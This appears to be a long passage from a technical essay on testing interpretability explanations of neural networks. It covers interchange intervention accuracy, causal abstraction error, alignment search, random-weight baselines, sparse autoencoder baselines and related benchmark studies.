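Experiment 3 uses a case from the previous section. The system has m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so their outputs always agree.

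An interchange copies m from a run on a source input, so the system and the explanation receive different values, whereas CAE gives both the same value.

| Source x | m copied in the system | m copied in the explanation | z in both after copying | z in the explanation if m is set to the system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

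After copying, the outputs match in every row. If the investigator sets m to 6 in both, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. In general, the gap is a third of m.

Comparing the values of m on an ordinary run would reveal the mistake without any intervention, since m is 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation at x = 1. The same comparison would expose the adder's reversed carry. The observational measures missed the fault because the researchers applied them only to the designated outputs. Comparing the geometry of the representations would not reveal the mistake, because the two versions of m are proportional. CKA therefore gives a perfect score, and a linear probe converts one version into the other.

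### Two surprising results for IIA

In experiment 5, the input is 0 or 1 and the system sets a variable M to 0 or 2. The output should be 1 when M is at least 2, but the wrong explanation puts the threshold at 1. The two rules disagree only when M is 1, which never happens without an intervention. Under the sampling scheme described earlier, one intervention in 18 sets M to 1 without also setting the output, so 30 interventions would have an 18% chance of missing the fault.

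The faithfulness test made detection harder in this experiment because disturbing unmapped variables occasionally pushed the system into the region that M normally never reaches. This raised the error of the valid explanation and narrowed the gap between the two explanations.

It is surprising that IIA detected this fault, because it copies states only from other runs. If those runs start from ordinary inputs, the copied value is 0 or 2, both rules give the same output, and IIA should be 100%.

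The result for experiment 6 is surprising in the opposite direction. The system is a real chain, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while in the wrong explanation y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. If the investigator runs both on x = 1 but copies m from a run on x = 3, the system should output 11 and the explanation 5. With x from 0 to 3, they should agree on only 4 of the 16 pairs, the same as in experiment 4, where IIA detected the disagreement.

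Details of the implementation may explain both results. For example, random noise in the source runs could produce values of M near 1, and a program that swaps only variables that have effects in the explanation would never swap m in experiment 6. IIA's misses in experiments 1 to 3 are better evidence of its limits, because they follow from its definition.

### Does the benchmark favour causal measures?

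The six experiments are further proof that an explanation can match a system's outputs and still be invalid. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers designed each case to be invisible in ordinary outputs.

The comparison is also partly circular. The benchmark defines a valid explanation as a causal abstraction of the system, and CAE estimates how far an explanation departs from being one, so with enough varied interventions it must separate valid explanations from invalid ones. The benchmark could still test whether CAE works with limited samples and noisy simulations, and it mostly did.

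The best reply is that the explanations did not come from the theory of causal abstraction. Physicists accepted the ideal gas law and the heat equation on other grounds, and engineers designed the 6502 to carry out its instructions. If these explanations pass the causal measures but fail the bottleneck scores, that counts in favour of the causal measures.

This reply works better for the valid explanations than for the invalid ones. Eight of the 28 faults only add Gaussian noise to the system. A physicist who took noisy temperature readings would not conclude that the heat equation was wrong. A measure that tolerates such noise may be doing what its user wants, but the benchmark counts that tolerance as a failure.

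A few of the valid pairs were also easier than they look. The researchers fitted the parameters of the Lotka–Volterra equations and the diffusion coefficient of the two-dimensional heat equation to the simulations. They simulated the magnet with its atoms held still, so the low-level model was a rigid grid of spins, much like the explanation.

Some rival measures were calculated from very few samples. The main comparison took about 100 hours on a laptop, nearly half of it for the gas, so the researchers used only 10 samples per evaluation for the gas and 5 for the two-dimensional heat system. The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion needs at least 20 samples to give a result. For the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences, the number of bins depends on the sample size, and 5 samples get 4 bins. The researchers warn that they used too few samples for the Sobol indices in several systems, so the poor scores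 don't show that the indices are uninformative.

Several measures also differed from their usual versions. Infidelity normally scores a list of attributions, but here it compared how strongly the system's outputs and the explanation's outputs responded to a small change in each input. The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion tested whether errors depended on the explanation's outputs, instead of the usual test of whether they depended on the inputs.

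### Few interventions inside the systems

In at least eight of the ten systems, the explanation contains only inputs and outputs. The gas law, for instance, gives pressure from volume and temperature, with no variables in between. Intervening on volume or temperature means choosing an input, and intervening on pressure affects nothing else. Without the faithfulness test, CAE therefore provides no more information about these systems than comparing outputs on the same inputs. If CAE separated valid from invalid explanations better, the reason must be how it measures and scales the differences.

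This applies to the only neural network in the benchmark, the compiled transformer. Its map covers only the three input numbers and the three output ranks, so none of the tests set a hidden activation. The network is also unusually tidy because a compiler wrote its weights from a known program. Training can spread one concept over many neurons or create backup mechanisms, and the benchmark does not test how well the measures work in either case.

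The evidence for faithfulness tests is similarly narrow. Most of the systems have no unmapped variables to disturb. One appendix lists the adder and the fly genes as exceptions, but another states that the adder has no unmapped variables. In the fly model, the unmapped variables seem to be outputs in more distant cells, which would be unlikely to affect the cells the explanation covers. The evidence for the tests therefore comes almost entirely from experiments 1 and 2, which the researchers designed to require them. There is still a strong argument for checking variables that are assumed to be irrelevant, but the benchmark provides little evidence of how often the check would change a verdict.

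Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of systems and faults is open to debate. They have released their code and suggest adding systems from other researchers and running blind evaluations. No replication appears to have been published yet. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists shared benchmarks with known mechanisms as unfinished work in interpretability. It also treats as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

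### How often a standard score misleads

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a common score picks the wrong explanation in trained networks. It studies circuits for four tasks in language models, such as naming the person who receives something or completing an acronym. The score is the KL divergence between the whole network's outputs and the circuit's outputs when other signals replace those from outside the circuit.

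They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, checking whether the circuit with the better KL score on 100 prompts also better reproduced the network's answers on 100 other prompts. (In one task they counted correct answers instead.) When testing on the second set of prompts, they always replaced the missing signals with ones from other prompts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the second set, for circuits from four automated search methods.

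| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With signals from other prompts, the KL score was wrong in roughly one pair in eight to one in four. Choosing at random would be wrong in about half of the pairs that differ, so the score is informative. Its mistakes were also mostly small: the circuit it wrongly preferred reproduced between 0.9 and 2 percentage points fewer answers on average. The score did much worse with zeros, partly because the second check used signals from other prompts and so didn't match the score's conditions. With signals from other prompts, two other common scores were wrong about as often as KL.

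These rates come from particular collections of circuits and measure success at reproducing answers, which is only a kind of output agreement. Geng and colleagues also ran the search methods on ten partly artificial networks with a known circuit for each task. In nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found reproduced the network's answers better on average than the known circuit did, by up to 2.5 percentage points. In the tenth, they did equally well. An investigator who picked the circuit with the best agreement would therefore usually have rejected the known one.

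## How a wrong explanation can pass an interventional test

An interventional test needs an abstraction map, and for a trained network the investigator usually has to search for one. A widely used method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm and a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables will occupy.
2. Convert the layer's activations into new coordinates with an adjustable, reversible function.
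3. Swap in the coordinates assigned to a variable from a run on another input, convert the result back into activations, and let the run finish.
4. Adjust the function until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps that the search did not use. DAS therefore optimises the same quantity that later serves as evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on how flexible the function is.

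### Perfect alignment with any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted function makes the test empty. Under five assumptions, some function aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the task that the network performs:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
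- At every layer, there are internal states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and still leave one unused in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable. They also prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.

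To see how the proof works, suppose a network computes a XOR b, and someone claims that it first computes v = a AND b, then outputs 1 if a OR b is true and v is false. The network need not compute AND anywhere. Because its internal state identifies the input, a complicated enough function can convert that state into a code that lists v, a and b. Suppose the test then runs the network with a = 1 and b = 0, but swaps in v = 1 from a run where both inputs are 1. The algorithm outputs 0 after this swap. No ordinary input produces the code v = 1, a = 1, b = 0, so the function can pair that code with a spare internal state from which the network also outputs 0. If the function does the same for every other impossible code, matching the algorithm's output each time, the IIA is 100%. The function encodes the algorithm's answers, so the network only needs to have internal states that lead to them.

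The theorem covers only interventions that copy values from other runs. It also proves only that a suitable function exists, and DAS might not find it. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of function to see how far the problem arises in practice. One left the neurons unchanged, one was linear and essentially rotated the activation space, and one was a reversible neural network, which can be highly nonlinear.

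They first used a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear functions, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped using the intermediate variables. With nonlinear functions, that apparent evidence disappeared because IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex function reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

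The nonlinear functions could not fit one algorithm, which stored the first object and made all the comparisons at the end. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of function. A nonlinear function trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55% even on its training data. The function could memorise a small set of swaps but probably lacked the capacity for the solution in the proof.

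The second experiment used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had a single internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned to name the receiver, but with nonlinear functions the researchers found near-perfect alignments for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. In the largest model, an eight-layer function gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of linear functions followed the model's accuracy more closely and was near-perfect only in the fully trained model.

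A model with random weights has no algorithm for naming the receiver, so the function must have learned the task itself. These models also violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the function's training data. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in training and testing.

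| Model and function | Familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nonlinear function | Near-perfect IIA | No alignment found |
| Trained model, nonlinear function | Near-perfect IIA | Perfect IIA |
| Trained model, linear function | Near-perfect IIA | Fairly high IIA |

Changing the names exposed the false alignment, which had passed the original test. This evidence comes from only one task, but it suggests that investigators should test a map on inputs that differ from its training data in ways that matter to the algorithm.

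### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations can also pass a test when the map is simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations. They also started from algorithms and looked for ways to place each algorithm's variables in the network. For just two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are distinct placements with an IIA of 100%.

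The 159 mappings are the more relevant result for interventional tests. The researchers checked the circuit interpretations only by comparing each neuron's activations with those of the neurons feeding into it, and did not swap states between runs.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates, because in these experiments the researchers searched only for circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

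Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The reduction was significant only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Having many explanations does not make any of them wrong. If one neuron stores a value and a neuron in the next layer copies it, an explanation can place the variable in either neuron and correctly predict the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues count two such explanations as incompatible because they place the variable in different neurons, but both can meet the consistency condition. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

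Some of the 159 mappings may still be invalid, because a perfect IIA doesn't test an explanation's internal rules or the unmapped variables. An investigator who finds two mappings with perfect IIA should look for an intervention for which they predict different results. If there isn't one, the evidence supports the claim that the network implements each algorithm, but not that either one is *the* algorithm.

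### Dormant pathways

A simple linear map can also mislead. Suppose a network receives a number x and has three hidden units, p, q and r. On every input, p = x, q = 0 and r = x. The output is r + 2q, which equals x and doesn't depend on p. Someone proposes that the network stores x in the sum p + q and reads the output from there.

To test this, an investigator runs the network on x = 1 and replaces p + q with its value from a run on x = 5, leaving p − q and r unchanged.

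| Run | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as the explanation predicts, and the explanation's predictions also hold for any other pair of inputs. The IIA is therefore 100%, although the network normally gets its output from r. The swap works because p carries information about x but has no effect on the output, while q affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing their sum transfers the information from p to q and activates a dormant pathway.

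Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating explanations, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that explanations found with DAS still let people predict and control the network.

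In this example, a person can control the output by changing p + q in the way described. But if both p and q are set to 0, the explanation predicts an output of 0, and the network still outputs x. The explanation therefore correctly describes the effect of one kind of intervention but is wrong about how the network normally works.

A faithfulness test can reveal the mistake if it changes the right variables. If the explanation were correct, r would not affect the output, but changing r alone from 1 to 5 in the first run changes the output to 5. Replacing both r and p − q with their values from the second run would not reveal the mistake, because the effects of the two changes cancel. Investigators should therefore change unmapped variables separately as well as together.

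The test result also depends on how q is disturbed. Adding random noise to q would change the output and so count against the correct explanation, that the output equals r. Copying q from other runs would leave the output unchanged, because q is 0 in all of them.

### States that no input produces

After the swap, the hidden units are in a state that no input produces, because p and r normally match and q is normally 0. The proof by Sutter and colleagues also relies on such states. They report that some researchers worry that methods like DAS may put new information into a network instead of revealing what is already there.

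It isn't obvious that an explanation has to be right about states that no input produces, but the 2026 benchmark by Méloux and colleagues treats an explanation as invalid even if its rule fails only in those states.

The answer should depend on what someone plans to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to edit the network's internal states needs to know how it behaves in unusual ones. But if they only want to know how the network handles ordinary inputs, a success that depends on an impossible state is poor evidence.

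The investigator can use representational evidence here by comparing each swapped state with the states that ordinary inputs produce. A large distance is a reason to look for a dormant pathway, though it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

### Tests that disagree with each other

Different interventional tests can accept different explanations. Causal scrubbing, like IIA, replaces internal states with states from other inputs. But it makes only the replacements that should not matter if the explanation is correct, and checks whether the network's average result stays the same. A full test of causal abstraction also compares the explanation's intermediate variables with the network's.

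| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit passes the whole input on to the output (in fact, it has no effect) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Its errors on individual inputs cancel out on average | Can accept | Rejects | Rejects |
| It includes an invented step that doesn't affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

In the first case, a unit is supposed to pass on the whole input. Every difference between inputs then matters, so causal scrubbing can only replace the unit's activation with one from an identical input. That replacement changes nothing, so the least informative explanation passes the test automatically.

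Causal scrubbing can also be the stricter test. Suppose one unit feeds two later units. An ordinary interchange intervention gives both the same replacement value, whereas causal scrubbing treats the two paths as separate and can send a different value along each, so it can test combinations that IIA can't. However, its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

An explanation that passes all three tests has stronger support, but the strictest combination isn't always appropriate. For instance, an investigator who wants to explain only ordinary behaviour may not care what happens when two copies of the same value differ.

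### A valid abstraction can mislead people who act on it

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that even a formally valid abstraction can give wrong predictions about actions. In their example, a system picks a number from 1 to 4 at random. The explanation describes the number with two binary digits, A and B (1 is 00, 2 is 01, 3 is 10 and 4 is 11), and treats them as independent coin tosses.

The only interventions on the system set the number, and each fixes both digits. The explanation predicts all these results correctly, so it is valid under one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions. But suppose someone wants B to be 0 and sets the number to 1. For do(B = 0), the explanation predicts that A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, when in fact A is always 0.

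Whether this refutes the explanation depends on whether setting the number to 1 counts as do(B = 0) or only as setting both digits. The definition of abstraction translates it as setting both, but people who use the explanation may read it as do(B = 0). Constructive abstraction, the stricter notion in the 2026 benchmark, would reject this map because both digits come from a single low-level variable.

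Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of the reverse. A model with two separate causes wrongly predicts the effects of some actions, under their rule for which actions count as interventions. Replacing the two causes with their sum gives a model that predicts the effects of all the actions correctly, although it is not a valid abstraction of the original model.

They trace the problem to an infinite regress. Causal abstraction translates low-level interventions into high-level ones, but someone still has to decide which real actions count as the low-level interventions, and that decision might require an even lower-level model. They consider neural networks an exception, because it is clear what setting a neuron's activation means.

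The same ambiguity arises when people change a network in other ways. For example, a developer could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on written principles. These methods may also change other traits, and researchers have no shared convention for deciding whether they count as the same intervention. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of changing an "honesty" activation may therefore be wrong about the effect of either kind of training.

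### Choosing among maps

The most direct response to the theorem is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear functions if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. But this assumption may exclude correct explanations. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers on a helix. Some would call these arrangements linear in a looser sense, so the restriction is open to interpretation.

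If the investigator doesn't know how the network represents a feature, simplicity can help, but the map has to be simple as well as the explanation. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed, while the eight-layer map did so from the start. The complexity a map needs is therefore evidence about the network, and a graph of IIA against map complexity gives more information than the best score alone.

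No principle determines how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers faced the same question with probes, which can also learn a task themselves if flexible enough. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or minimising its description length, but never settled on an answer. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear functions because the functions' IIA followed the model's performance, but admitted they could not justify this formally.

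Jørgensen and colleagues consider counting only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, and show that whether a model's prediction is right can then depend on how simplicity is measured. In their example, a person walks to one of six positions and gets a reward at positions 1, 3 and 5 or a penalty at 2, 4 and 6. The first three positions are on the left, so a model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. The model is right if the simplest way of going left is to choose one of those three positions at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, which leads to position 2, the person gets a penalty every time.

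We also can't use simplicity to choose between explanations that are about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is enough reason to dismiss a completely different account.

New inputs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a measure of simplicity, as long as the candidate explanations make different predictions for them. In the coloured-digit experiment, for example, a greenish 9 distinguishes an explanation based on size from one based on hue.

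### Accepting several explanations

Investigators can also judge each explanation by how useful it is, rather than look for a single correct one. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic position, in which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict the system, control it or make decisions. Two algorithms with perfect IIA may then both be acceptable.

Under this position, the investigator must still state the use in advance. In the dormant-pathway example, the explanation based on p + q is good enough for steering the output by swaps but not for removing the information about x. The nonlinear maps for random language models could control the output for familiar names but not for new ones. If people will use an explanation on new inputs, it has to pass tests on new inputs, even by a purely practical standard.

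The pragmatic position is less satisfactory for finding out why a network behaves as it does. Two explanations that work equally well for controlling its current behaviour may lead an investigator to expect different behaviour after further training. For this purpose, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, including a causal justification for leaving components out. They also recommend looking for explanations supported by several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. They leave open whether even this would always identify a single explanation.

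## Setting baselines, ordering the tests and reporting the result

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

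Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar false findings about neural networks. In one demonstration, they gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe still predicted from the network's internal states whether a review was positive, more accurately than guessing. Someone who didn't know the weights were random might have concluded that the network had learned to represent sentiment. To avoid this mistake, an investigator needs to know what score a meaningless explanation would get.

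### Comparing with random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose the following test:

1. Analyse the real network and record the score.
2. Make a copy with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on it, including any search for the best layer or abstraction map.
3. Do this for B random copies, and count the number k that score at least as well as the real network.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k)/(B + 1). A small p means that random networks rarely score so well.

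With 20 randomised copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. An investigator who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 5% threshold among them needs at least 239 copies for any layer to pass. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each copy requires fewer copies. The researchers claim that full randomisation removes every false finding of this kind, but up to one random network in twenty would still pass at a 5% threshold.

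The test assesses whether a score is evidence for an explanation, not whether the explanation is correct. Suppose an investigator fits the chain to the three-variable system and gets an R² of 1. The investigator then makes random versions of the system by redrawing the coefficients in the rules for m and y, and refits the chain to each version. As long as m still varies with x, the chain fits every version perfectly, so p is 1. The correct explanation also gets a p of 1, so a perfect R² is no evidence for either of them.

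Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers can still carry the information, because much of it is already present in the input words and random layers pass it on.

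The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. By its final layers, the trained network did significantly better than the random copies. So most of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings, though the trained later layers added something.

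The right baseline depends on the claim. A baseline that keeps the embeddings tests whether the later layers contribute anything. Randomly rotating the internal states tests whether individual neurons have a special role, but it is useless as a baseline for a linear probe, which scores the same before and after a rotation. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

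### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated it. The scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

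The descriptions for the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network still carries information about its input, so it can have a feature that responds to one particular word. So a high score is not evidence that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues found that they could better distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how widely a feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while features of random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

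Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they let each feature's direction move only slightly from a random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance in the network's internal states, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.88 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72.

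These results are less damaging than they look, because "slightly" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees and leaves plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. The accuracy of identifying a concept from a single feature didn't reflect this, since it was 0.70 with either fixed or fully trained directions. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

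Effects on the output can also separate trained features from random ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that the effects of trained features became more explainable in later layers, while those of random features remained uninterpretable even there.

### Trying the method on a system with known workings

An investigator can use a random network to check whether a method finds mechanisms that aren't there, but needs a system with known workings to check whether it finds real ones. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor while it ran three video games.

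"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each of a simulated processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and testing whether it could still run three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 stopped none. The other 385 were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of addition, that many programs use, but a naive investigator might conclude that some are specialised for Donkey Kong. An analysis of the processor's wiring was similarly misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when there is physically only one.

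Jonas and Kording intervened on the processor by removing transistors, but this was not enough to produce a good explanation. They were not testing a high-level model that predicted what each removal should do, and starting a game involves many functions at once. They suggest that the removals could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may matter for other programs, or other transistors may have compensated for their removal.

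### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The investigator chooses the questions an explanation must answer, how often each question comes up, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error. Since the investigator can ask only a limited number of questions, any choice of explanation is uncertain. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions.

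This approach helps to separate four problems that need different remedies:

- The estimate varies between samples or training runs. The investigator needs more data and should report the variation.
- Even the best allowed explanation fits badly. The investigator needs to allow other kinds of explanation.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The investigator needs more informative interventions or a justified restriction on which explanations to allow, and should otherwise report all of them.
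- The measure doesn't match the claim. For example, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

The choice of questions can still favour a preferred explanation. Reporting the choice doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see it.

### A working order

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can rule an explanation out.

| Step | What a failure means | What to change |
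|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its scope | No result could count against the claim | Specify the variables, map, inputs and acceptable error |
| 2. Compare outputs and intermediate values on ordinary inputs | The explanation, the map or the scope is wrong | Find the inputs that cause errors, then correct the rule or map, or narrow the scope |
| 3. Compare the score with baselines | The score is not evidence for the explanation, which may still be right | Use a simpler map or a measure that fits the claim better |
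| 4. Intervene on the explanation's variables | A causal link, a rule or the map is wrong | Correct it, or claim only to predict outputs |
| 5. Disturb the variables left out | An omitted variable affects the behaviour | Add the variable, or limit the claim to its normal values |
| 6. Repeat on new inputs | The explanation or map fits only the original data | Simplify the map or narrow the scope |

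When stating the claim in step 1, the investigator should identify which variables are relays and name the most plausible rival explanations. These rivals help in choosing interventions for step 4.

Step 2 should use only tests that a correct explanation has to pass, within the stated error. This excludes representational similarity analysis and description length, because a correct explanation can score badly on both. They can still help researchers choose which explanation to test next.

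Interventional scores need baselines too. Using a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues got an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. The investigator should therefore repeat step 4 on copies of the network with random weights, using the same search for a map.

If an intervention in step 4 doesn't change the output as predicted, the variable may have no effect, as in the chain, or a backup path may be compensating for the change. The investigator can look for a backup path by changing other components at the same time.

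The map has to stay fixed in step 6. If the investigator changes anything after a failure, the data that prompted the change can't confirm the new version, which has to be tested on new inputs and interventions. These rules are for testing claims, and an investigator who is still looking for ideas can explore more freely.

Most of this is computationally feasible even for large models. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, several baselines need at most one extra run of the network over the data, and investigators can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty.

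### When nobody can intervene inside the system

Economists can't set most of the variables in an economy, neuroscientists can set only a few of those in a brain, and many language models are available only through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. When researchers can make fewer interventions, they can rule out fewer explanations.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues give an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits reproduce every output: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out B alone, because the network outputs 1 but B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. If nobody can set A or B, the investigator should report all three circuits.

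An investigator who can only use a model through an interface can still change the inputs and make claims about how the outputs respond. Changing the inputs was enough to show that the coloured-digit classifiers relied on hue. These claims assume that the provider doesn't change the model or any hidden instructions between tests. Claims about intermediate steps need more evidence. The model's own written reasoning can suggest hypotheses, but Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues cite several studies in which such reasoning didn't reflect the actual computation. The investigator could also study a similar model with public weights, but would have to assume that both models work the same way.

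Decoding a stimulus from activity in a brain region supports the claim that the activity carries information about the stimulus, provided the result beats a suitable baseline. If damage to the region impairs a behaviour, this supports the stronger claim that the behaviour depends on the region, assuming the damage did not also affect something else, such as nerve fibres passing through. A lack of impairment is harder to interpret because, as Jonas and Kording note, other regions can take over.

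Economists often look for an outside event that changes one variable without directly affecting the others. In the three-variable system, suppose an event raises m by 1 without changing x. If it affects y only through m, the change in y is the effect of m. The true change is 0, while the chain predicts 1.5. But if the event also raises y directly by 1.5, the chain will seem right. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the event has no direct effect on y, which the data on x, m and y can't confirm.

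Economists can also test an explanation on a simulation, in which they can set any variable. The result applies to the real economy only if the simulation responds to interventions as the economy does.

### A sample report on the gas laws

The gas simulation by Méloux and colleagues, which used 128 particles at a density of 0.05, shows what a report should include. The table gives the causal abstraction error (CAE) of each law when it predicts one quantity from the other two.

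| Quantity predicted | Error of the ideal gas law | Error of the van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.0231 | 0.0135 |
| Volume | 0.0397 | 0.0520 |
| Temperature | 0.0278 | 0.0435 |

In this table, the van der Waals equation has a lower error than the ideal gas law only when predicting pressure. The ideal gas law does better in the other two directions, yet Méloux and colleagues summarise these results by calling the van der Waals equation "marginally more faithful across most conditions".

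A report on the ideal gas law might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At equilibrium, volume and temperature determine pressure according to the ideal gas law |
| Regime | Density 0.05 and temperature about 3.42, in the simulation's units |
| Interventions | Fix volume and temperature, and let pressure adjust |
| Sample size | 10 per evaluation |
| Result | CAE of 0.0231, compared with 0.0135 for the van der Waals equation |
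| Uncertainty | No error bars for these figures |
| Deliberately wrong laws | CAE of about 0.7 with a temperature exponent of 0.5, and 0.42 with 1.5 |
| Variables left out | Particle positions and velocities, with no faithfulness test |
| Known failures | Density above 0.45, temperature below 1, gas out of equilibrium |

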